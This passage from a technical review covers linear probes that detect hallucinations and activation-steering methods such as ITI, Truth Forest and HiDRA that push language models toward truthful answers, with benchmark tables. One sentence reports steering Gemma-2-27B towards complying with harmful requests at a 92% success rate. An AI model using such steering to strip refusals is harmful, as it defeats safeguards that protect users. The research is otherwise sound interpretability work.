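An answer's score is then δ·h. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, adjusts all the weights together. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on three models and three sets of written answers. The mean AUROC was 0.834 for the difference of averages and 0.928 for logistic regression, or 0.952 with a strong penalty on large weights. When the researchers removed δ from the hidden states, logistic regression's AUROC fell to 0.499.

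They conclude that a single shift in the average, δ, dominates the signal. The collapse to chance when δ is removed is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because correct and incorrect answers then have the same average in every remaining direction. That leaves a linear classifier almost nothing to work with, however the network had arranged the information. The scores are a better measure. On its own, δ achieved about three-quarters of the best probe's advantage over chance (0.334 out of 0.452).

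The rest comes largely from cancelling noise. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state contains a truth signal plus an effect of the topic, and another contains only the effect of the topic. The second coordinate is useless alone, but subtracting it from the first leaves a clean signal. A method called linear discriminant analysis does this for all coordinates at once:

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together within each class. A hidden state has about 4,000 coordinates, so a few thousand answers give a poor estimate of Σ. With a more conservative estimate, the method reached 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between δ and the best probe.

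These results favour logistic regression with a strong penalty. A small neural network never differed from it by more than 0.002. A method that first reduces the hidden state to three dimensions did better with 200 labelled answers or fewer, but logistic regression was ahead from about 500. All these figures come from written answers, and the pilot with Qwen raises doubt that the same direction would work on generated ones. In models that also process images, *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found no hallucination signal that was close to one-dimensional. This matters for steering, which often adds a single vector.

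### Picking one answer out of thirty

Orgad and colleagues also used their probe to re-rank 30 answers to each question, sampled at temperature 1. On TriviaQA, Mistral-7B-Instruct was right 63% of the time with greedy decoding. The most frequent of the 30 answers was right 67% of the time, and the answer the probe ranked highest was right 71% of the time. The researchers then sorted the questions by the pattern of the 30 answers.

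| Pattern in the 30 answers | Greedy | Most frequent | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at least half the time, but not always | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time, correct at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 32% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, at least one correct | 23% | 38% | 56% |

In one example, the model had to name the town in southeast Wales that became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered Caerleon 29 times and the correct answer, Blaenavon, once, but the probe chose Blaenavon. A case like this is good evidence of a recall failure that hidden states can reveal, because neither how often the model gave each answer nor how hard the question was points to Blaenavon.

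However, a system cannot use the probe only where it helps, because the table's categories depend on knowing the right answer. From the outputs alone, it cannot distinguish twenty identical right answers from twenty identical wrong ones. Orgad and colleagues trained further probes to recognise the categories, and the one for consistently wrong answers had an AUROC of only 0.67. On questions the model mostly answered correctly, choosing by probe did ten percentage points worse than choosing the most frequent answer.

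The overall gain also depended on the model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 73% accuracy with the probe and 71% with the most frequent answer. Without instruction tuning, Llama-3-8B reached 68% either way, and Mistral-7B did worse with the probe (62%) than with greedy decoding (63%) or the most frequent answer (65%). A random sample from that Mistral model was right 54% of the time, compared with 64% for the instruction-tuned version, so more of the probe's candidates were wrong. Orgad and colleagues present the experiment as a diagnostic, not as a method for reducing errors.

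### Difficulty, recall and style

On TriviaQA, the probe at the end of the question reached 0.76 before Mistral-7B-Instruct had begun its answer. Since there was no answer to check yet, the probe must have been predicting whether the model would succeed on that question. Such a probe may help decide when to abstain, but it gives every answer to the same question the same score.

A probe trained to predict correct answers may largely be detecting whether the model recalls anything about the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, illustrate this with two errors. A model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with Portland is guessing, because it has learned little about her. A model that completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with Chicago is also wrong, but is using a strong association from its training data.

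The researchers separated the two kinds of error by blocking attention from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B made 8,787 errors on 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata, and 1,406 of these errors were associated.

For a Llama model, a probe on the last token distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. For a Mistral model, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. The number of monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, which contains no information about the answer, gave 0.87 on Llama's unassociated errors and 0.48 on its associated errors. The subject's fame alone was therefore enough to achieve most of the probe's performance on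 unassociated errors.

The sorting rule partly explains this, because it selects errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. But measurements not used in the sorting show the same pattern. For example, the hidden states at the subject's name were about equally large for associated errors and correct answers, and smaller for unassociated errors. An AUROC of 0.69 could still reflect some information about truth, but it is a poor basis for trusting answers about famous people and places, where associated errors are most common. These errors made up 14% of all answers in the most popular of three groups of subjects and 1% in the least popular.

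The same overlap limited fine-tuning. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors before fine-tuning, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe's prediction depends on the question. Using 12 models and four sets of questions, they blocked all later tokens from attending to the question's key words, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it did not. Answer-anchored predictions also remained largely stable when the model processed the answer without the question.

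If a probe's verdict stays the same when the question is removed, it cannot come from comparing the answer with the question. It may reflect the answer's style, its general plausibility, or facts that a long answer restates, as when a response gives Columbia as the capital and then mentions the South Carolina State House.

Question-anchored cases involved better-known subjects, and the model answered them correctly more often. Luo and colleagues infer that the probe relies on the question when the model has the relevant knowledge and on the answer alone when it does not. This fits Cheang and colleagues' account of recall, although the difference in accuracy could partly be a product of the method. If blocking the question makes the probe more likely to label any answer wrong, only answers it had labelled right will change category.

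The distinction is still useful in practice. Luo and colleagues trained one probe for each kind of case and used a third to set the weight of each. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.812 on TriviaQA and from 0.702 to 0.746 on Natural Questions. Adjusting the attention from the answer to the question, only during probing, raised it further, to 0.831 and 0.791.

### Controls

A developer should first train a classifier on surface features, as Villuri and colleagues did, and see how much the probe adds. In Lee and colleagues' datasets, answer length had an AUROC of at most 0.61, and removing its influence changed the probe's score by no more than 0.003. Length therefore doesn't explain the probe's performance, but other aspects of style, such as cautious wording, still might. For questions about people and places, the features should also include the subject's fame, because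 page views did so well in Cheang and colleagues' test.

Another common check is to shuffle the labels and train again. Lee and colleagues' probe then scored 0.500, as it should. A higher score would have suggested a fault in the evaluation, such as test answers leaking into the training data. The check cannot show that the real labels track truth, because a probe that detects only style would pass it too.

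All answers to a question must go into either the training data or the test data, so that the probe can't get credit for recognising a question it has learned usually goes wrong. Balancing right and wrong answers across the split, as Lee and colleagues did with 4,135 answers to TruthfulQA, does not prevent this by itself. They do have other evidence that their direction was not tied to individual questions. They divided TruthfulQA into two halves with different categories of question, and the directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Even when the questions are separated, a probe can still recognise that a new question is hard, so within-question AUROC is also needed.

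A probe that works on new questions may still fail on a new task. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above 0.5, but scoring each answer by the lowest logit in the exact answer usually worked about as well and required no training. The probes transferred best between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense.

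Even this limited transfer was measured generously. The researchers used the token and layer that worked best on the target dataset, and reported either the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever was larger. A probe that ranked most wrong answers above right ones therefore counted as a success, although a user without labels would not know to reverse it. Labels from the new task give limited help. When Lee and colleagues adapted Mistral-7B probes with 500 examples from another dataset, the mean AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on that dataset. Truth directions from different datasets were nearly at right angles to each other.

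The labels themselves need an audit. Suppose a share *a* of the answers labelled correct are really wrong, and a share *b* of those labelled wrong are really correct. If the mistakes are unrelated to the probe's score within each true class, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.85 would appear as 0.815. Random labeling mistakes therefore make a probe look worse than it is, but systematic ones can make it look better, as with Villuri and colleagues' keyword grading, which depended partly on wording. A person should read a random sample from each group, along with the answers where the probe and the labels disagree most.

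## Steering activations while the model writes

Steering is meant to change a model's answer, which a probe can only score. Most steering methods for truthfulness build on inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. ITI needs labelled answers to a few dozen or a few hundred questions and adds almost no computation.

ITI acts on attention heads. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Each head produces 128 numbers for the current token, and the layer's output matrix then converts them to the size of the residual stream. ITI has four steps.

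1. Run the labelled questions and answers through the model and record every head's output at the last token. Train a linear probe for each head on four-fifths of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest.
2. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues usually kept 48 of the 1,024.
3. For each of these heads, subtract the average output for false answers from the average output for true ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction θ. Then measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.
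4. While the model writes, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head at every new token. The number α sets the strength.

The attention part of layer *l*, which the layer adds to the residual stream, becomes

a_l = Σ_h Q_h (z_h + α σ_h θ_h)

Here z_h is the output of head *h*, and Q_h is that head's part of the output matrix. For all other heads, θ_h is zero and nothing changes.

For example, suppose a head outputs two numbers instead of 128, and its average output is (0.36, 0.28) for true answers and (0.30, 0.20) for false ones. The difference is (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.10, so θ is (0.6, 0.8). If σ is 0.10 and α is 15, the method adds 15 × 0.10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2). An output of (0.20, 0.40) becomes (1.10, 1.60).

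With these invented numbers, the shift is fifteen times the distance between the two averages, so it carries the output well beyond where true answers normally lie. Yet even when Li and colleagues pushed the chosen heads by 20 standard deviations in random directions, LLaMA-7B's answers barely changed. They suggest that changing a single head can do little damage to fluency or knowledge, while pushing many heads in a purposeful direction can change a general tendency such as telling the truth.

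The added vector does not depend on the question or on the words written so far. Multiplying it by Q_h gives another constant, and the constants from all the chosen heads in a layer add up to a single vector:

b_l = α Σ_h Q_h σ_h θ_h

A developer can save this vector, b_l, in the model file as a bias, a fixed list of numbers that the layer adds to its output every time, and then run the model as usual. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosts models edited this way, including *honest llama 7B*, which uses K = 48 and α = 15, and *honest llama2 chat 7B*. However, the bias pushes every answer in the same way, including answers that were already right.

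### ITI's results on TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues used two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to judge each answer, one for whether it was true and the other for whether it was informative. Their main score multiplies the two percentages, so a model cannot do well simply by declining to answer.

The best-known result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The paper's abstract calls this score truthfulness, but the share of true answers was slightly higher, rising from 32.7% to 66.6%. The share of informative answers, found by dividing the combined score by the share of true answers, fell only from about 99% to 98%, so Alpaca did not achieve its gain by refusing to answer.

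Steering reduced informativeness more in Vicuna, another fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. Its share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. About one answer in six was uninformative after steering, compared with one in fourteen before. The prompt makes uninformative answers easy to give, because it includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, along with an example of that reply.

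Li and colleagues also compared ITI with other ways of using the same 5% of TruthfulQA's questions. One was few-shot prompting, which places example questions with true answers in the prompt. The multiple-choice score is the share of questions on which the model gives a true answer a higher probability than any of the listed false ones.

| LLaMA-7B, with 5% of the questions | Combined | True | Multiple choice |
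|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% | 24.2% |
| ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% | 25.9% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 51.4% | 53.5% | 32.5% |

Few-shot prompting did better than ITI and needs no access to hidden states. Adding ITI to few-shot prompting gained another 1.9 points. ITI alone barely changed the multiple-choice score, so it altered what the model wrote much more than which listed answer had the highest probability.

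In the published answers, the model originally predicted seven years of bad luck when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, but after steering it answered that the pieces will break. Among 22 questions about superstitions, eight answers changed from false to true and none changed from true to false. Some of the published corrections are doubtful. For example, one answer was counted as corrected even though it claims that winters in London and New York are similar, while the reference answer says that New York's are colder and snowier. Li and colleagues checked answers by hand without knowing which model had written them, and found that the automatic judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

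### Choosing the direction, the heads and the strength

The direction matters a great deal. In a test that used half of TruthfulQA to find the heads and directions and the other half to evaluate them, LLaMA-7B had a combined score of 30.5% without steering. Li and colleagues tried four directions, each at its own best strength:

| Direction | Combined score |
|---|---|
| From the false average to the true average | 42.3% |
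| The probe's own weights | 34.8% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 33.4% |
| Random | 31.2% |

The score for the difference of averages had a standard deviation of about five points across runs, but it beat the score for the probe's weights by more than that.

The probe's weights are better at telling true answers from false ones but worse for steering, probably because of how a probe cancels noise. In the earlier example, the first coordinate mixes truth with the topic, and the second contains only the topic. The probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding this vector to the hidden state raises the first coordinate but also lowers the second, which changes what the state encodes about the topic without making it more truthful. The difference of averages is (1, 0), so adding it doesn't change the second coordinate.

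Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, found the same pattern for a different behaviour. When they steered Gemma-2-27B towards complying with harmful requests, a direction computed as a difference of averages succeeded on 92% of requests, while one from linear discriminant analysis, which corrects for noise, succeeded on 68%. Another reason they suggest is that estimating the noise reliably takes far more examples than they had.

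The choice of heads matters too. Steering all the heads in LLaMA-7B gave a combined score of 35.4% at best, compared with 42.3% for the selected heads. Li and colleagues also tried steering individual coordinates selected across all heads. This produced more true answers than steering selected whole heads (55.3% compared with 45.1%) but a lower combined score (39.2%). It also changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text more. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unsteered model, which is zero when these probabilities are unchanged, was 1.95 for individual coordinates and 0.27 for whole heads.

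No theory predicts the best values of K and α, so Li and colleagues tried a range of combinations. They used 5% of the questions to find the directions and another 5% to compare results, and chose K = 48 and α = 15. As α increases, the model gives more true answers but also says "I have no comment" more often, so the combined score rises at first and then falls. A developer who chose α by the share of true answers alone would set it too high, because a model can avoid false answers by always saying "I have no comment".

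Li and colleagues recommend a higher α for users who are extremely cautious about false replies and a lower one for those who also need helpful answers. Their later tests covered all of TruthfulQA, apparently including the 81 questions used to choose K and α. This overlap would slightly favour ITI.

### More than one direction

TruthfulQA covers topics as varied as superstitions, law and people with similar names, and a single direction may not suit them all. In *Truth Forest*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained several probes for each head and penalised any overlap between their directions. They then added the directions together, giving each less weight than the one before. The method still adds the same vector for every question, but that vector captures more of the differences between true and false answers.

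Chen and colleagues also cut each of the probes' training answers at a random point, so that the examples resemble the partial answers the method will steer. ITI, by contrast, finds its directions from completed answers but applies them while the model is still writing.

The second change, cutting answers at random points, mattered far more. On LLaMA-7B, the combined score rose from 29.6% to 36.7% with several directions, to 49.7% with random cuts, and to 50.2% with both. The best version scored 63.2%, using random cuts and a single direction computed as a difference of averages. The same kind of direction taken from completed answers reached only 42.1%. Fewer than half of the 48 best heads were the same for cut and completed answers, so judging a finished answer and steering an unfinished one seem to rely on partly different heads.

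Truth Forest raised the share of true answers from Llama 2-7B from 40.8% to 74.5%. The combined score for truth and informativeness rose less, from 37.5% to 56.0%, because the share of informative answers fell from about 92% to 75%. The chat version showed the same tendency on 23 questions about people who are easily mistaken for someone else. Fourteen answers changed from false to true, but at least ten of them became "I have no comment". One question described an American producer called Elon. The model answered "Elon Musk" before steering, and steering removed that name without supplying the right one.

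*Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) uses different directions for different kinds of error. The method calculates the difference between true and false answers separately for each question, sorts these differences into clusters, and trains a set of probes for each cluster. As the model writes, it adds the directions from all the clusters, each with a strength that depends on its own probe. On LLaMA-7B, the combined score was 23.1% without steering, 27.6% with ITI along the probe's weights, and 40.4% with clustered directions. The unsteered score is lower than the one Li and colleagues reported because Wang and colleagues had to replace the original judge, which OpenAI had withdrawn, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

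Other methods calculate a new vector for each question. *TruthFlow* (2025) does this with a flow-matching model, a network that learns to carry points from one distribution to another, in this case from hallucinated states to truthful ones. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, choose both the heads and the direction anew. During training, they measure how well each head separates a question's true and false answers:

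s = ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖² / (v⁺ + v⁻)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the head's average outputs for the true and false answers, and v⁺ and v⁻ measure the spread around those averages. A small network learns to predict *s* from the head's output, and the method steers the 48 heads with the highest predicted *s*. A second network adjusts the usual difference of averages for each question. It learns to make true answers more probable than false ones, and the best answer more probable than other true answers.

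On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the combined score from 62.0% to 85.1%. Choosing heads for each question gave 74.2% by itself, and adjusting the direction by itself gave 83.3%, so most of the gain comes from the network that adjusts the direction. That network trains directly on the probabilities of TruthfulQA's answers, which makes the method closer to fine-tuning than ITI is. The model did not reach this score by refusing to answer, since it replied "I have no comment" to 36 of the 817 questions, fewer than the 56 for which that reply is appropriate.

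### Adjusting the strength

A fixed strength pushes an answer that is already true just as hard as a false one. Wang and colleagues let a probe set the strength at each step. If *p* is the probe's estimate that the head's current output is truthful, the method multiplies the direction by

α(1 − p + β)

where β is a constant chosen in advance. With β = 0, an output that the probe rates at 0.9 gets a push of 0.1α, and one it rates at 0.2 gets 0.8α. The push can no longer be stored as a bias, because it changes with the text, but the full method lengthened a run through TruthfulQA by only about 2%.

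Adjusting the strength also brought only a small benefit, raising the combined score from 27.6% to 29.7% with a single direction and from 40.4% to 42.3% with clustered directions. Ten human evaluators rated 47.9% of the full method's answers true, while the automatic judge rated 58.0% true. For the unsteered model, the two figures were almost equal (23.4% and 24.0%), so the judge overstated the improvement by about ten points. On Llama 2-Chat, the human evaluators found a slightly larger improvement than the judge did.

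Steering worked less well in larger models because replies such as "I have no comment" became more common. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by combining their method with few-shot prompting. With LLaMA-65B, 72.3% of answers were then true, compared with 58.1% for few-shot prompting alone. But the score combining truth and informativeness rose only from 48.8% to 50.4%, which means that the share of informative answers fell from about 84% to 70%.

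A more selective approach steers the model only when an error seems likely. In *FACTCHECKMATE*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) train a classifier on the model's hidden states for the question, before the model has written anything. If the classifier gives the model a 30% chance or less of answering correctly, a second network produces a vector and adds it to the hidden state of the question's last token, in one layer. The model then writes its answer without further steering. The second network learns from questions the model got wrong, and the network's target is the model's hidden state after reading the question with the correct answer.

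The classifier was right on 70–79% of questions from Natural Questions, depending on the model, compared with about 50% for guessing. Alnuhait and colleagues argue that it does not simply recognise hard questions, because a classifier trained on the word vectors that enter the network scored only about 52% on a set of medical questions. This is weak evidence, since unprocessed word vectors carry little information about a question's meaning. Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's hidden states can predict a model's errors about as well as its own hidden states can.

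The paper's abstract describes the steered answers as 34.4% more factual. GPT-4o compared the steered and unsteered answers to each question, and 34.4% is the average difference in how often each side won, not a gain in accuracy. Alnuhait and colleagues chose this measure because exact matching with the reference answer had missed the improvements they saw. In their example, the reference answer is May 2024, the unsteered model answers "2025", and the steered model answers "May", which is closer but leaves out the year.

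### Non-linear methods

Adding a vector moves every hidden state along a straight line. If truthful and untruthful states differ in a more complicated way, this may miss the difference or disturb other information. TruthX, a method from 2024, addresses this with an autoencoder, a network that converts its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from the code. According to Liao and colleagues, TruthX learns separate codes for meaning and truthfulness, and finds its direction among the truthfulness codes. This is meant to make an answer more truthful without changing what it is about. A later comparison, *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024), applies TruthX to ten layers at a strength of 4.5 for multiple-choice questions, and reports that these settings were the best in TruthX's original experiments.

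*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024) replaces ITI's linear probe with a small neural network, but uses it only to choose which attention heads to steer. As in ITI, the method adds a fixed vector to each chosen head. It also averages the hidden states over the last few tokens of an answer instead of using only the final one. The best version used four tokens for the probe and six for the steering direction.

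The tests used only LLaMA-2-7B and multiple-choice questions. On TruthfulQA, the model scored 33.5% without steering, 36.4% with ITI and 50.2% with the new method. The new method scored 43.0% without the neural probe and 40.8% without the extra tokens, so both changes helped. Larger neural probes did worse, probably because TruthfulQA has too few questions to train them. The benefit from the extra tokens is consistent with Truth Forest's finding that the final token of a finished answer is a poor guide to steering.

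Pham and colleagues' method, HiDRA, addresses a different weakness. The difference of averages is zero when true and false answers have the same average, even if their spreads differ. Suppose one coordinate is 1 or −1 equally often for true answers, and 3 or −3 equally often for false ones, so both averages are zero. HiDRA applies LeakyReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant such as 0.7. The averages now differ, at 0.15 for true answers and 0.45 for false ones.

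HiDRA first multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix A of random numbers, which expands it to 8,192 or 16,384 coordinates. It then applies LeakyReLU (φ), adds a difference of averages *d* calculated in this larger space, and reverses both operations:

h′ = A⁺ φ⁻¹(φ(Ah) + αd)

A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, which converts the result back to its original size. The matrix needs no training.

On TruthfulQA, HiDRA raised the combined score from 38.5% to 42.7% for Gemma-2-2B and from 34.9% to 39.1% for Llama-3-8B. An older method based on differences of averages in the original space reached 40.6% and 37.1%. Pham and colleagues used only 81 questions and kept about half of them for testing, so a single answer is worth about 2.5 percentage points, which is more than HiDRA's lead over the older method. They also report results at the best of several strengths. For Gemma, the share of true answers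 fell from 70.0% to 67.5%, so the combined score rose because the answers became more informative.

### One model, and other sets of questions

Each of these methods looks strong in its own paper, partly because the papers use different models and judges. Liao and colleagues compared several of the methods on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, using TruthfulQA.

| Method | Combined | True | Informative | Multiple choice |
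|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.0% | 69.5% | 89.2% | 39.1% |
| TruthX | 64.9% | 71.8% | 90.3% | 42.8% |
| Few-shot prompting | 66.4% | 67.4% | 98.4% | 41.4% |
| ITI | 69.0% | 79.8% | 86.4% | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.5% | 71.2% | 97.6% | 39.3% |
| Adaptive activation steering | 72.6% | 79.6% | 91.2% | 42.2% |
| Truth Forest | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.3% | 41.5% |
| Query-routed editing | 85.1% | 89.6% | 95% | 63.3% |

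Apart from Liao and colleagues' own method, the steering methods in this table raised the combined score by 3 to 11 points and the multiple-choice score by at most 4. Liao and colleagues also tested two other methods, whose results fell outside this range. Householder Pseudo-Rotation reached a combined score of 78.5% and a multiple-choice score of 50.1%. LITO, which tries several steering strengths and uses a classifier to choose among the resulting answers, fell to a combined score of 52.6% because only 62.3% of its answers were informative. ITI had doubled Alpaca's combined score but added only seven points here. It did slightly better than few-shot prompting, whereas Li and colleagues had found the opposite with LLaMA-7B.

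These figures still come from the question set used to learn the directions. Several papers applied directions learned from TruthfulQA to other question sets. All scores below are multiple-choice accuracy, in percent.

| Method and model | Natural Questions | Other sets |
|---|---|---|
| ITI, LLaMA-7B | 46.6 to 51.3 | TriviaQA 89.6 to 91.1; MMLU 35.7 to 40.2 |
| Truth Forest, LLaMA-7B | 43.9 to 44.3 | None |
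| Adaptive activation steering, LLaMA-7B | 50.6 to 52.5 | MMLU 35.0 to 36.9 |
| Non-linear ITI, LLaMA-2-7B | Not tested | MMLU 38.5 to 40.3; ARC 41.2 to 44.3; OpenBookQA 27.3 to 33.9 |
| Query-routed editing, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Gain of 5.2 points | TriviaQA, gain of 3.7 points |

The gains on Natural Questions are small. The three papers that tested LLaMA-7B report unsteered scores from 43.9% to 50.6%, a difference larger than any of the gains. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write one plausible wrong answer to each question and counted the model correct when it gave the right answer a higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%, so ITI took LLaMA-7B from slightly below chance to slightly above it.

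ITI's improvement on MMLU did not carry over to the other Llama model, LLaMA-2-7B, either. When Hoscilowicz and colleagues applied ITI to it, the MMLU score stayed at about 38.5% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 41.2% to 40.3%. Non-linear ITI improved both scores, but how much steering disturbed the model's predictions on web text differed from test to test. This suggests that the researchers used different settings for each set of questions, which would favour their results.

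Query-routed editing transferred best to Natural Questions, but it gained much more when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. On Natural Questions, it gained 17.2 points after training on that dataset and 5.2 after training on TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, the corresponding gains were 14.5 and 3.7 points. Much of what the method learns therefore seems specific to the dataset it was trained on.

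Pham and colleagues tested HiDRA's effect on free-form truthfulness only with TruthfulQA. In a separate test, they had Gemma-2-9B choose between answers, one of which was a hallucination. Steering away from hallucination reduced the average probability of the hallucinated answer from 0.29 to 0.08, but the test had only 50 questions.

FACTCHECKMATE is the exception among these methods because Alnuhait and colleagues let the model write its own answers to Natural Questions and to medical exam questions. They also trained on both datasets, so the result does not show that the method transfers to others. They compared answers using GPT-4o's preferences, which do not measure how many wrong answers became right. Multiple-choice tests do not measure this either, because a steered model can rank "Oasis" above one wrong band and still name a different wrong band when it writes the answer itself.

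## Which errors steering corrects

A direction can predict errors without having any causal effect on them. Right and wrong answers may tend to lie at different points along it, even if moving the hidden state along it doesn't change whether an answer is right. ITI's gains on TruthfulQA suggest that steering can move a model away from popular falsehoods, but they don't show whether it can turn a wrong name, date or calculation into the right one.

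### Counting the answers that change

Suppose a model answers a share A of questions correctly. Steering turns a share f of its wrong answers into right ones (the fix rate) and a share b of its right answers into wrong ones (the break rate). Accuracy then changes by

(1 − A)·f − A·b

If the model was right 80% of the time before steering, accuracy rises only when f (the fix rate, or share of wrong answers that steering corrects) is more than four times b (the share of right answers it makes wrong). The fix rate alone is therefore weak evidence that steering helps.

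The break rate also shows when a vector only pushes the model towards one kind of output. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies sign errors in mathematics, where a model writes minus instead of plus or the reverse. A vector that makes the model write plus more often will correct some wrong minuses but also spoil some right ones. The study therefore tests steering separately on wrong minuses, wrong pluses, right minuses and right pluses.

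Studies also need the same counts for a random direction of equal length, because any large change to the activations disturbs the network and will alter some answers by chance. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers the events in generated stories, a random direction lowered the rate of the target behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. The probe's direction moved the rate by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, so most of its effect was specific to that direction.

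### Recall failures and missing knowledge

Simhi and colleagues used steering to test whether recall failures (HK+) really differ from missing knowledge (HK−). To separate the two, they first checked six answers from a model to each question. If all six were wrong, they classed the question as missing knowledge, which happened for about 30% of TriviaQA questions and 60–64% of those in Natural Questions. They left out the 3–5% of questions with mixed results. Recall failures were questions that the model passed in this test but got wrong after a new introduction. The introductions included instructions to be truthful, various personas, ordinary requests for help, and a story with deliberate typos about students who need only a pass mark.

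For each kind of error, the researchers steered 48 attention heads much as ITI does, adding five times the difference between the averages. The ranges below cover the four kinds of introduction. The last column shows the right answers lost by steering with the recall-failure direction.

| Model and questions | Recall failures corrected | Missing knowledge corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
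| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 18–21% | 5–7% | 1–3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 13–17% | 5–7% | 2–5% |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 14–19% | 6–7% | 2–3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Natural Questions | 7–13% | 4–7% | 3–6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 11–19% | 2–5% | 4–7% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 13–23% | 4–6% | 1–4% |

Steering corrected a larger share of recall failures than of missing knowledge in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and introduction, though in one the shares were only 7.3% and 4.9%. Simhi and colleagues reason that steering adds no outside information, so a model must already hold any answer that steering recovers. The small share of corrections under missing knowledge may be lucky guesses or facts that the model held but did not produce in the six attempts. How errors are sorted into these two types depends on the prompt. When the researchers removed the worked examples,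 only about 80% of the classifications stayed the same.

The result is weaker as evidence that the direction itself causes the corrections. The steering tables include no random direction as a control, and since a slightly different prompt can fix a recall failure, almost any disturbance might recover some of those answers. Each kind of error also had its own steering direction, so the comparison does not show how a single direction affects both.

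Steering every answer would usually have done more harm than good, even on questions the model knew. With the ordinary requests for help, Llama-3.1-8B would get about 52 wrong and 948 right out of 1,000 TriviaQA questions that passed the six-answer test. Steering would correct 16% of the errors, gaining 8 answers, but it would also lose 3% of the right answers, or 29. The same arithmetic gives a net loss in 23 of the 24 combinations. The exception is Mistral-7B on Natural Questions with the truthful instructions, where steering would gain 22 answers and lose 13.

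A system would therefore have to steer only where a recall failure seems likely. The model's certainty doesn't reliably identify these failures, because the models gave between 9% and 43% of these wrong answers with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure. Probes were better at detecting these confident errors. A probe trained with one introduction lost less than five percentage points of accuracy when used with the others. But two models seldom had recall failures on the same questions, so each model needs its own probe.

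Where the vector enters the network also matters. With Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, Simhi and colleagues tested four sites, using a multiplier of five at each. At three of them, they steered the five layers where right and wrong answers were easiest to tell apart.

| Where the vector was added | Recall failures corrected | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0% | 0% |
| Feed-forward parts | 32% | 85% |
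| Attention parts | 15% | 93% |
| 48 attention heads | 13% | 98% |

The trial had at most 100 questions of each kind, so the differences are rough estimates. Steering corrected no more than 4% of the missing-knowledge errors at any site or strength. In the residual stream, it corrected none because it made every answer wrong, including those that had been right. If the researchers had published only the 0% fix rate, the direction would have seemed to have no effect.

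### A correction rate of exactly zero

A well-controlled failure would be strong evidence that a predictive direction is not causal. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report the most complete failure so far in *Detection Without Correction*. They tested seven models with between 117 million and seven billion parameters on 500 TriviaQA questions. Just before the model wrote its first word, they added a difference of averages in one layer, at three positive and three negative strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

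The reported accuracies imply that the seven models made about 2,400 errors between them. Many of these were probably errors that no steering method could correct. GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, answered only 13% of the questions correctly, and most of its errors presumably came from missing knowledge. The two largest models made only about 460 of the errors.

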